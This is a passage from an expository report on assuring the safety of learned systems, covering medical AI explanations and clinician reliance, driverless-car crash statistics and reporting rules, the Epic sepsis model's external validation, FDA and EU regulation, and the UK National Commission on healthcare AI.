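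Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, acknowledge the troubling result that explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models. They still think critics of these methods go too far, because doctors' accounts of their own judgements are often unfaithful too, and colleagues find them useful anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the AI's answer alone. With heat maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

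### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A larger experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, had less encouraging results. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with output from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose half of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

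| Model | No explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians still followed the biased model even though some of the heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The improvement of about two points with heat maps could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but the heat maps clearly did not undo the harm caused by the biased model.

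Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation that helped people resist such errors would be very valuable.

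Recent evidence mostly supports the JAMA finding. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including deliberately wrong predictions, and just two of these found a benefit. In one of the others, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong answers. Most of the 51 studies were small and at high risk of bias, but two of the better ones also found no clear benefit from explanations. Among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians who received AI predictions with heat maps did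 not change their diagnoses at all.

Experiments published in 2026 help explain why trust and safety diverge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% but didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

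Those two results are compatible. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an explanation persuades people to accept ten more of its answers, whatever their quality. On average they accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one, so their overall score improves even though they are no better at spotting errors. This makes some positive studies hard to interpret. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found that explanations improved performance among 4,302 people recruited online, but a higher overall score doesn't establish that they caught more errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could not have measured whether people caught errors. The distinction is vital in a safety-critical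 system because the person is often there to catch the AI's rare errors.

The lung-lesion experiment shows that explanations can help people catch errors, so their design probably matters. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, both safety studies with positive results tested methods meant to make clinicians think again. One used contrasting explanations, and the other used "frictional" AI, which is designed to make it harder to accept an answer without thought.

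### An explanation as one item in a safety case

A developer who wants to rely on explanations can therefore treat their usefulness as a claim that needs evidence. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three further claims support it:

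- The method is right: it explains the correct thing and is faithful enough to how the model works.
- The context is right: the explanation reaches the people who need it, when and where they need it.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the template to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to make a diagnosis. Nobody can interpret the inner workings of either network, but a specialist can compare the map with the scan, much as in a normal examination. This gives the specialist a chance to catch the first network's errors, but less help with the second network, which might draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate map.

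The audience for the pedestrian detector's explanations might be the engineers who review failures before each release. The developer would run occlusion on every missed pedestrian in the test set, list the suspicious patterns, and attach the follow-up tests. A sharp rise in misses on images without stripes would be a defeater for the claim that the detector works away from crossings. If the rate stayed the same, the developer would have removed one doubt, but the explanation could not rule out other shortcuts. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) likewise concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but are not enough to assure safety.

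Ward and Habli want evidence that explanations are faithful, relevant and satisfactory to their audience. The experiments suggest that satisfaction is weak evidence, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that leads them to accept errors. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites a stricter principle, that any such requirement must have a clear link to a safety outcome. If a developer claims that explanations help an operator catch mistakes, the obvious evidence is a trial in which the system makes mistakes.

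### What pilots need from an explanation

EASA's concept paper separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that pilots and other operators need during a flight. Operators should receive understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its result, at a suitable time. The developer must decide which outputs need an explanation. The explanation must be clear enough for the operator to judge whether the output is appropriate, and its detail should suit the task, the situation and the operator's expertise. EASA also wants the system to alert the operator when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

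An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers the last three kilometres to the runway in about 40 seconds. Studying a heat map of the runway detector's camera image would take time the pilots need for flying. With a short message such as "runway position uncertain, low sun", they would know what to check through the window. Before relying on the display, the developer should test it in a simulator with the detector making errors, because pilots may find a message clear and still follow it towards a straight road beside the airport that the detector has mistaken for the runway.

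## The case for judging systems by their record in use

Simulator trials, test sets and safety cases can include only the mistakes that their designers thought of, and they can only predict how a system will behave once other people use it. Some engineers, researchers and road-safety officials therefore give most weight to how the system performs in use. They accept that a manufacturer needs some evidence before release, but they think only a continuous record of what the system does, open to outside checking, can settle whether it is safe. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that driverless cars should be judged "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video.

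### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Verifying Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 would therefore take 15,000 encounters without a miss.

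American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show that its driverless cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a maker would need to drive them 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take almost 14 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

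No manufacturer can drive that far before release. Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but they count as evidence only if the simulator resembles the road, which was one of the weaker assumptions in SMIRK's safety case.

It takes far less driving to measure the rate of more common outcomes, such as injury crashes. Waymo, which has the longest record of driverless taxi service in the United States, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would therefore be enough to show a lower rate. But minor crashes are only a partial guide to deaths, because different faults may cause minor and fatal crashes.

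### When past miles stop counting

The rule of three applies only if each past mile is a fair and independent sample of future miles. Learned driving systems violate this condition in several ways.

A fleet that covers 5 million miles a week needs 60 weeks to reach 300 million, and its operator may update the software many times in that period. Strictly, each update restarts the count. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, partly because splitting them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. Although it has more data than any other company, Waymo does not rely on its record alone to approve a new release, but puts each one through a separate safety process and safety case.

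A system's crash record also varies with where it drives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4% higher. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and comes from cities with little snow, so it is weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive on a Minnesota freeway in January.

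A fleet with a large total mileage may also have driven very few miles in the conditions that matter. If 1% of a fleet's 300 million miles were on wet roads at night, that would be 3 million miles. With no deaths on record, the upper bound on the death rate in those conditions would be one per million miles, 100 times the bound for all 300 million miles.

Finally, the cars all run the same software, so their failures are not independent. A faulty update could cause a thousand cars to make the same mistake on the same morning, which seldom happens with human drivers. A clean record gives little assurance against a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred.

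These problems affect tests before release at least as badly. They are a reason not to treat any total, even 300 million miles, as enough, and to keep adding to the record after each change.

### A sepsis model outside the hospitals that trained it

A well-known example of a system's record in use contradicting its maker's figures is a medical model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

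Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan the figure was 0.63. With the alert set at a score within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

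| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Many of the correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

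Good documentation would have given a buyer several reasons for doubt. A datasheet would have shown how old the data was and how few health systems it came from. It would also have had to state how Epic defined the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that counting scores from up to three hours after onset raised the result to 0.80, close to Epic's own figure, but a model can look accurate by that measure and still flag sepsis too late to help. The news outlet STAT reported that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so some high scores may have reflected a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

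However, Epic could not have documented the Michigan result before the sale, because the result depended on Michigan's patients and on how quickly its doctors recognised sepsis. Incident reports would probably not have revealed the problem either, because a case of sepsis that the model misses looks like any other case. Researchers found the failures only by comparing thousands of stored scores with the patients' outcomes.

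Epic disputed the findings. In October 2022, about 16 months after the study, STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. It had changed the definition of onset, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Even a local test can go out of date. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and other colleagues found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when COVID-19 arrived. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020.

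### How the record is made

A useful record starts with the system's own logs. For the pedestrian detector, these would include the software version, the car's speed, the camera images from the last few seconds, the detector's scores and the command sent to the brakes. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Someone then has to match the logs to outcomes, as at Michigan, because a detector that misses a pedestrian has no detection to log.

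Operators also have to report serious events. The main American rule for cars is the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their ODD, and to "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 106 companies named in the order must report crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

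| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other crashes with property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
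| Lesser damage, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

An allegation in a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start a company's deadline for reporting a crash, even if the company hasn't confirmed it. Companies must correct important details if they later receive new information. NHTSA expects roughly 9,600 reports and updates a year.

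Under the order, whether a pedestrian detector's failure must be reported would depend on the car it is in. If a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, its operator would have five days to report the crash. The same crash would need no report if the car's only automation were emergency braking, which alone ranks below Level 2. Ghost braking would often go unreported even in the taxi, because a report is required only if the braking leads to a crash, and a gentle rear-end bump causing less than $1,000 of damage is exempt.

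NHTSA rejected a proposal to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and in May 2026 it decided to keep the order in its current form while it plans a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* described mandatory reporting as essential to the agency's safety work.

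Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will need a post-market monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The plan explains how the provider will collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Providers will also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died, although medical devices mostly follow their own incident rules.

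### Permission to change a device in advance

A record is of little use if the manufacturer can't act on it quickly. A significant change to a medical device in the United States normally needs a new application to the FDA, which discourages companies from retraining a model whose performance has begun to decline. In 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which lets manufacturers make planned changes without a new application, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

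The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company may make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the stated method. The agency must review any change outside the plan.

For example, a company that sells a device for reading electrocardiograms might plan to retrain the model each year on data from new hospitals. It could promise to release a new version only if sensitivity stays above 84% on test patients whose data the developers have never seen, and falls by no more than two percentage points in any age group. The plan might also state how the company will inform users and restore the old version if complaints rise.

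These plans suit faults that a company can anticipate. Epic could have planned to retrain its model for each hospital, but would have been less likely to plan for a pandemic. Each new version also has to pass tests before release, which brings back the problem that the record in use was supposed to solve. But the tests can now include cases the device got wrong in practice.

### Generative devices and the FDA's discussion paper

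Generative AI, which produces new text or images, makes testing before release harder still. A device that answers patients' questions in free text can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs and may give different answers to the same question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, including some about "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks with some independence.

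According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's summary, the FDA would set its expectations for a device by how important its output is to a patient's care and how independently it acts. A tool that drafts a note for a doctor to check would need less evidence than one that orders a treatment itself. Before approval, each device would go through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

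After approval, the manufacturer might have to monitor both its own product and the foundation model, the general-purpose model underlying it. As Lee and colleagues warned, the model's owner may update it without notice. The FDA also asks whether the owner could submit a confidential master file about the model, which the agency would use when reviewing devices built on it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

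Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *GenAI* that there were more than 500 and that their advice conflicted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two measures in principle in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

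Such devices may be harder to monitor than cars. Airbag deployments are easy to count, but an error in a plausible summary of a patient's history may go unrecorded unless someone checks the summary against the original notes. The FDA had already asked for advice on this kind of problem in September 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the request covered performance measures, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

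### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the most developed record of any learned system in public use. Waymo and IIHS researchers have produced the two main recent comparisons with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged 78% too minor to count. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

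| | IIHS researchers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | The same four and Atlanta |
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower | Not a headline measure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | No deaths | 95% lower |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 76% lower (one crash) | 93% lower (injury crashes only) |
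| Crashes involving cyclists | 19% higher (three crashes) | 86% lower (injury crashes only) |

The percentages compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The 68% figure is fairly robust. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%, and even if the researchers had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

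The pedestrian and cyclist figures in the IIHS study are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The absence of deaths is also weak evidence of safety, because human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, which gives them a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's own mileage total is still too small for a firm conclusion about deaths, as the company acknowledges. By the rule of three, even no deaths in 271.3 million miles would be compatible with a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

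Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the crash list, the mileage and the method so that others can repeat the calculation. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a scientific journal. One adjustment raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters.

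The choice of human benchmark can matter more. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, but they also use different comparison areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its taxis drive most. Those streets have more crashes, which raises the human crash rate. Waymo's approach is probably fairer to its cars, though it depends on more modelling.

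Empty cars also improve the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied driverless cars from several companies and estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. Empty cars don't explain the whole benefit, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo car is occupied.

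The average human driver may be the wrong standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a system "safe". Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

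### Crash counts without mileage

All the rates above are for Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate them. The IIHS researchers also found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox and 50 involving Cruise, which later closed its driverless taxi service after a crash that injured a pedestrian. Zoox's crash rate would match Waymo's driverless rate if Zoox had driven about 8 million miles, but would be ten times as high if it had driven 800,000. Federal reports on driver assistance also leave out the distance people drove with those systems engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported new deaths from these records, which are partly redacted.

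This is a serious objection to relying on the current record. NHTSA answers that it designed the order to find defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since even one crash can expose a dangerous fault, but it leaves cities and passengers unable to tell which fleets are safer. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation.

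Researchers have tried to work around the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates mileage by interpolating between the totals that Waymo has published, but this method doesn't work for companies that publish none. Jang avoids using mileage by comparing the types of crash. In the more serious rear-end collisions, human drivers hit the car in front as often as another car hit them from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. This suggests that they are good at not running into things, but Jang stresses that a mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

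The crash descriptions that companies write are another weakness. Jang had a language model read them and identify which car struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these crashes from the text. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison.

A federal fix may come eventually. According to the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned regulations, NHTSA will seek comments on how to assess automated driving, including measures for tracking safety outcomes.

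### The risk to the public while data accumulates

A system's record in use can show that it is dangerous only after it has endangered people. In 2026 American investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither the child nor the other people on the street had agreed to take part in gathering evidence.

Waymo's reply draws on a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But that argument holds only if the cars are already somewhat safer, which the early miles are supposed to establish.

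Companies and hospitals can collect much of a system's record at lower risk. A hospital can run a sepsis model on current patients without showing anyone the scores, and a car maker can run a detector while a person drives and compare its decisions with the driver's. Such trials would have exposed the sepsis model's missed cases, though they can't show how doctors or pedestrians respond to the system. After that, a company can start with a small fleet and agree in advance on when to stop.

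Stopping rules can also fail to catch a dangerous fleet. Suppose a regulator allows a new fleet one million miles and will suspend it at the eighth injury crash. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average 3.8 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet as safe as they are would have only a 4% chance of being suspended. But a fleet with twice their crash rate would have a 52% chance of completing the million miles. Allowing more miles would make the test more reliable, but would lead to more injuries if the fleet is dangerous.

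A system's record in use can't replace evidence from before release, because someone has to decide whether the first million miles are an acceptable risk. The public also gains little from taking that risk if nobody can calculate the crash rate. If a fleet's operator keeps its mileage private, the town where it drives may see every crash report and still not know whether its streets have become safer.

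## What is owed to the people affected

A regulator could obtain a self-driving taxi fleet's mileage from its operator in confidence, work out the crash rate and decide to let the taxis keep operating. Local residents would still not know the rate. Advocates for patients and road users argue that people who bear a risk have their own claim to information about it, so a manufacturer that has told the regulator everything has met only part of its duty.

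A regulator decides for a whole population whether a system's risks are acceptable. But a patient still has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, a road crew whether to close a lane before working in it, and a bereaved family whether to sue. Knowing that the regulator approved the system helps them very little. Regulators also make mistakes, and outsiders can catch those mistakes only if they can see what the regulator relied on.

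### Four reasons and the information each requires

People may want information in order to give or refuse consent, avoid harm, contest a decision, or obtain redress after an injury. A document that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

| Reason | What the person needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | That an AI component is involved, how often it is wrong for people like them, and what the alternative is | Before use |
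| Avoiding harm | The conditions in which the system performs badly, and any recalls or warnings | Before and during use |
| Contesting a decision | What part the AI output played, which facts it relied on, and who can overrule it | Soon after the decision |
| Redress | What the system recorded, which version was running, what the maker knew, and who is responsible | After the injury, sometimes years later |

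The heart device in the FDA's invented example misses 16% of people who have the disease. A patient who knows this, and knows that an ultrasound scan is the alternative, can ask for the scan. But doctors seldom discuss such tools. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) points out that patients don't usually hear about older decision aids, such as automatic readers of electrocardiograms, even though informed consent matters a great deal in medicine.

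People need details of a system's weaknesses to avoid being harmed by it. If a real car shared SMIRK's difficulty with the construction worker, a contractor who knew about it could park a truck between the traffic and the crew. A warning could therefore save a life before the detector is repaired, but it is a poor substitute for the repair, and a maker should not be able to blame a road worker who never read it.

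A person can contest a decision only if somebody made one about them and can still change it. A patient whom a hospital places low on a waiting list can ask it to reconsider. A patient whom a sepsis model fails to flag has just as much reason to object, but probably doesn't know that the model scored them. If a car's AI fails to detect a person half a second before the car reaches them, that person has no time to appeal.

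Pedestrians get little from the first three kinds of information. A driverless taxi may pass thousands of people in a day, who can refuse the risk only by staying off the street. They can avoid some dangers if they hear about them, and redress comes only after they are hurt. Porter and colleagues would therefore let a trusted regulator consent for them. To earn that trust, the regulator must have the power to refuse and enough independence from the manufacturer to use it, and it must publish its reasons in enough detail for a critic to dispute them. Even pedestrians who never read a test result have a strong claim to an open decision, because the regulator is deciding for them.

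### What patients and the public asked for in Britain

The most extensive recent evidence of what affected people want comes from healthcare. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Alastair Denniston, a practising eye specialist, and Henrietta Hughes, a practising general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, led it. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

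Its online call for evidence ran for about six weeks and drew 761 responses. Separate discussions with professional and industry bodies involved more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and other representatives, according to the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). The charity National Voices ran online focus groups for 26 people whom consultations often miss: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Another 78 members of the public attended longer workshops. These numbers add up to about 1,000, so most of the 12,000 presumably answered surveys or polls. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) describes one such survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 National Health Service (NHS) staff, in which 55% of the public said that technology improves the quality of care.

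The call for evidence exposed a sharp division. The UK government's summary of the research gives these answers to a question about the present rules:

| Respondents | Rules too loose or somewhat loose | Rules too restrictive or somewhat restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | – |
| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | – | 65% |

People chose whether to respond, so the 77% probably overstates the worry among patients in general. The workshops are a better guide to what people think once they have had time to consider it. Ipsos ran them for the Health Foundation, an independent charity, in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. Participants heard from experts, worked through real uses of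 AI and then debated what regulation should achieve. They put accuracy first, treated human oversight as a condition of using AI at all, wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, and insisted that AI should not mean worse care for any group. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* adds that they valued accuracy and oversight above faster adoption.

The views of seventy-eight people can show what people ask for when they understand the choices, but not how common an opinion is. The focus groups gave similar answers and were more specific about information. Participants wanted to know in plain language when a service uses AI and what the AI does. They also wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where necessary. They cared more about who would answer for harm than about technical explanations of the system. People with a learning disability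 also set firm limits on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and the young people objected to AI that nobody had told them about.

### The Commission's proposals and the government's reply

The Commission recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, which it compared to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the model would get fuller authorisation only after performing safely there. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that the early hospitals would have to show they were ready, with extra controls and a plan for collecting evidence.

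As with a small first fleet of driverless cars, the first patients would help to produce the evidence that later ones rely on. They therefore have a particularly strong claim to be told that the model is still being tested, and telling them is more practical than telling pedestrians who encounter a driverless car.

Monitoring would continue after authorisation for as long as a device is in use. The Commission also wants manufacturers to report more regularly on performance, and wants the MHRA to have stronger powers, including the power to issue fines. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to do the monitoring.

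The Commission recommended that people should be able to search easily for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. This would be modelled on the MHRA's online profiles of medicines, which show reports of suspected side effects. The Commission also recommended a "proportionate approach" to telling patients when AI is used in their care, which would allow a hospital to say less about a low-risk tool than about one that influences a diagnosis.

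A searchable list of incidents would be useful, but without figures on how much each device is used, it could mislead people, as crash counts without mileage do. If one device had 12 reported incidents among 2 million patients and another had three among 5,000, the second would look safer in the list even though its incident rate was 100 times as high. Failures that nobody notices, such as the sepsis model's missed cases, would not appear. The proposal also covers only medical devices. HTN notes that the MHRA does not regulate some voice tools as devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to check, so a patient might not find the software that wrote their notes. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it has begun investigating such voice tools in hospitals because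 people do not fully understand their effect on safety.

The Commission was less definite about redress. It asked the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can obtain redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, and it proposed that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals state who controls which risks. Its respondents had not agreed on who should be liable when an AI device contributes to an injury.

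The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance doesn't yet give patients any new rights. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that ministers will "explore" staged authorisation and work with others to improve redress, and that a full plan is due by spring 2027. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA will also test monitoring methods in the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators try out new rules on real products.

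### The European right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation must come from the organisation that used the system, such as a hospital or a bank, rather than from the system's maker.

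The right covers only systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. It excludes one entry on that list, safety components in critical infrastructure. It therefore does not cover most of the systems in which an AI failure could kill someone.

| System | Does Article 86 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | No | Vehicle law governs it, and Annex III does not list it |
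| AI in a pacemaker or scanner | Generally no | Medical device law governs it, and Annex III does not list it |
| Safety component in a power grid or road traffic control | No | Annex III lists it, but Article 86 excludes it |
| System that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients | Yes | Annex III lists it under essential services |

Article 86's limits make some sense, because the article helps people contest decisions, and a detector that misses a child has made no decision about the child that a court could reverse. Explaining a power cut would likewise not restore the supply. But the Act gives people outside Article 86 no other individual right to learn why a safety component failed.

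The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Engineers might use the same kind of counterfactual explanation to investigate why a system missed a pedestrian, but it is more useful in credit decisions because people understand their own income and payment history. The right rarely helps patients, however, because a doctor normally makes the final decision.

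### Evidence after an injury

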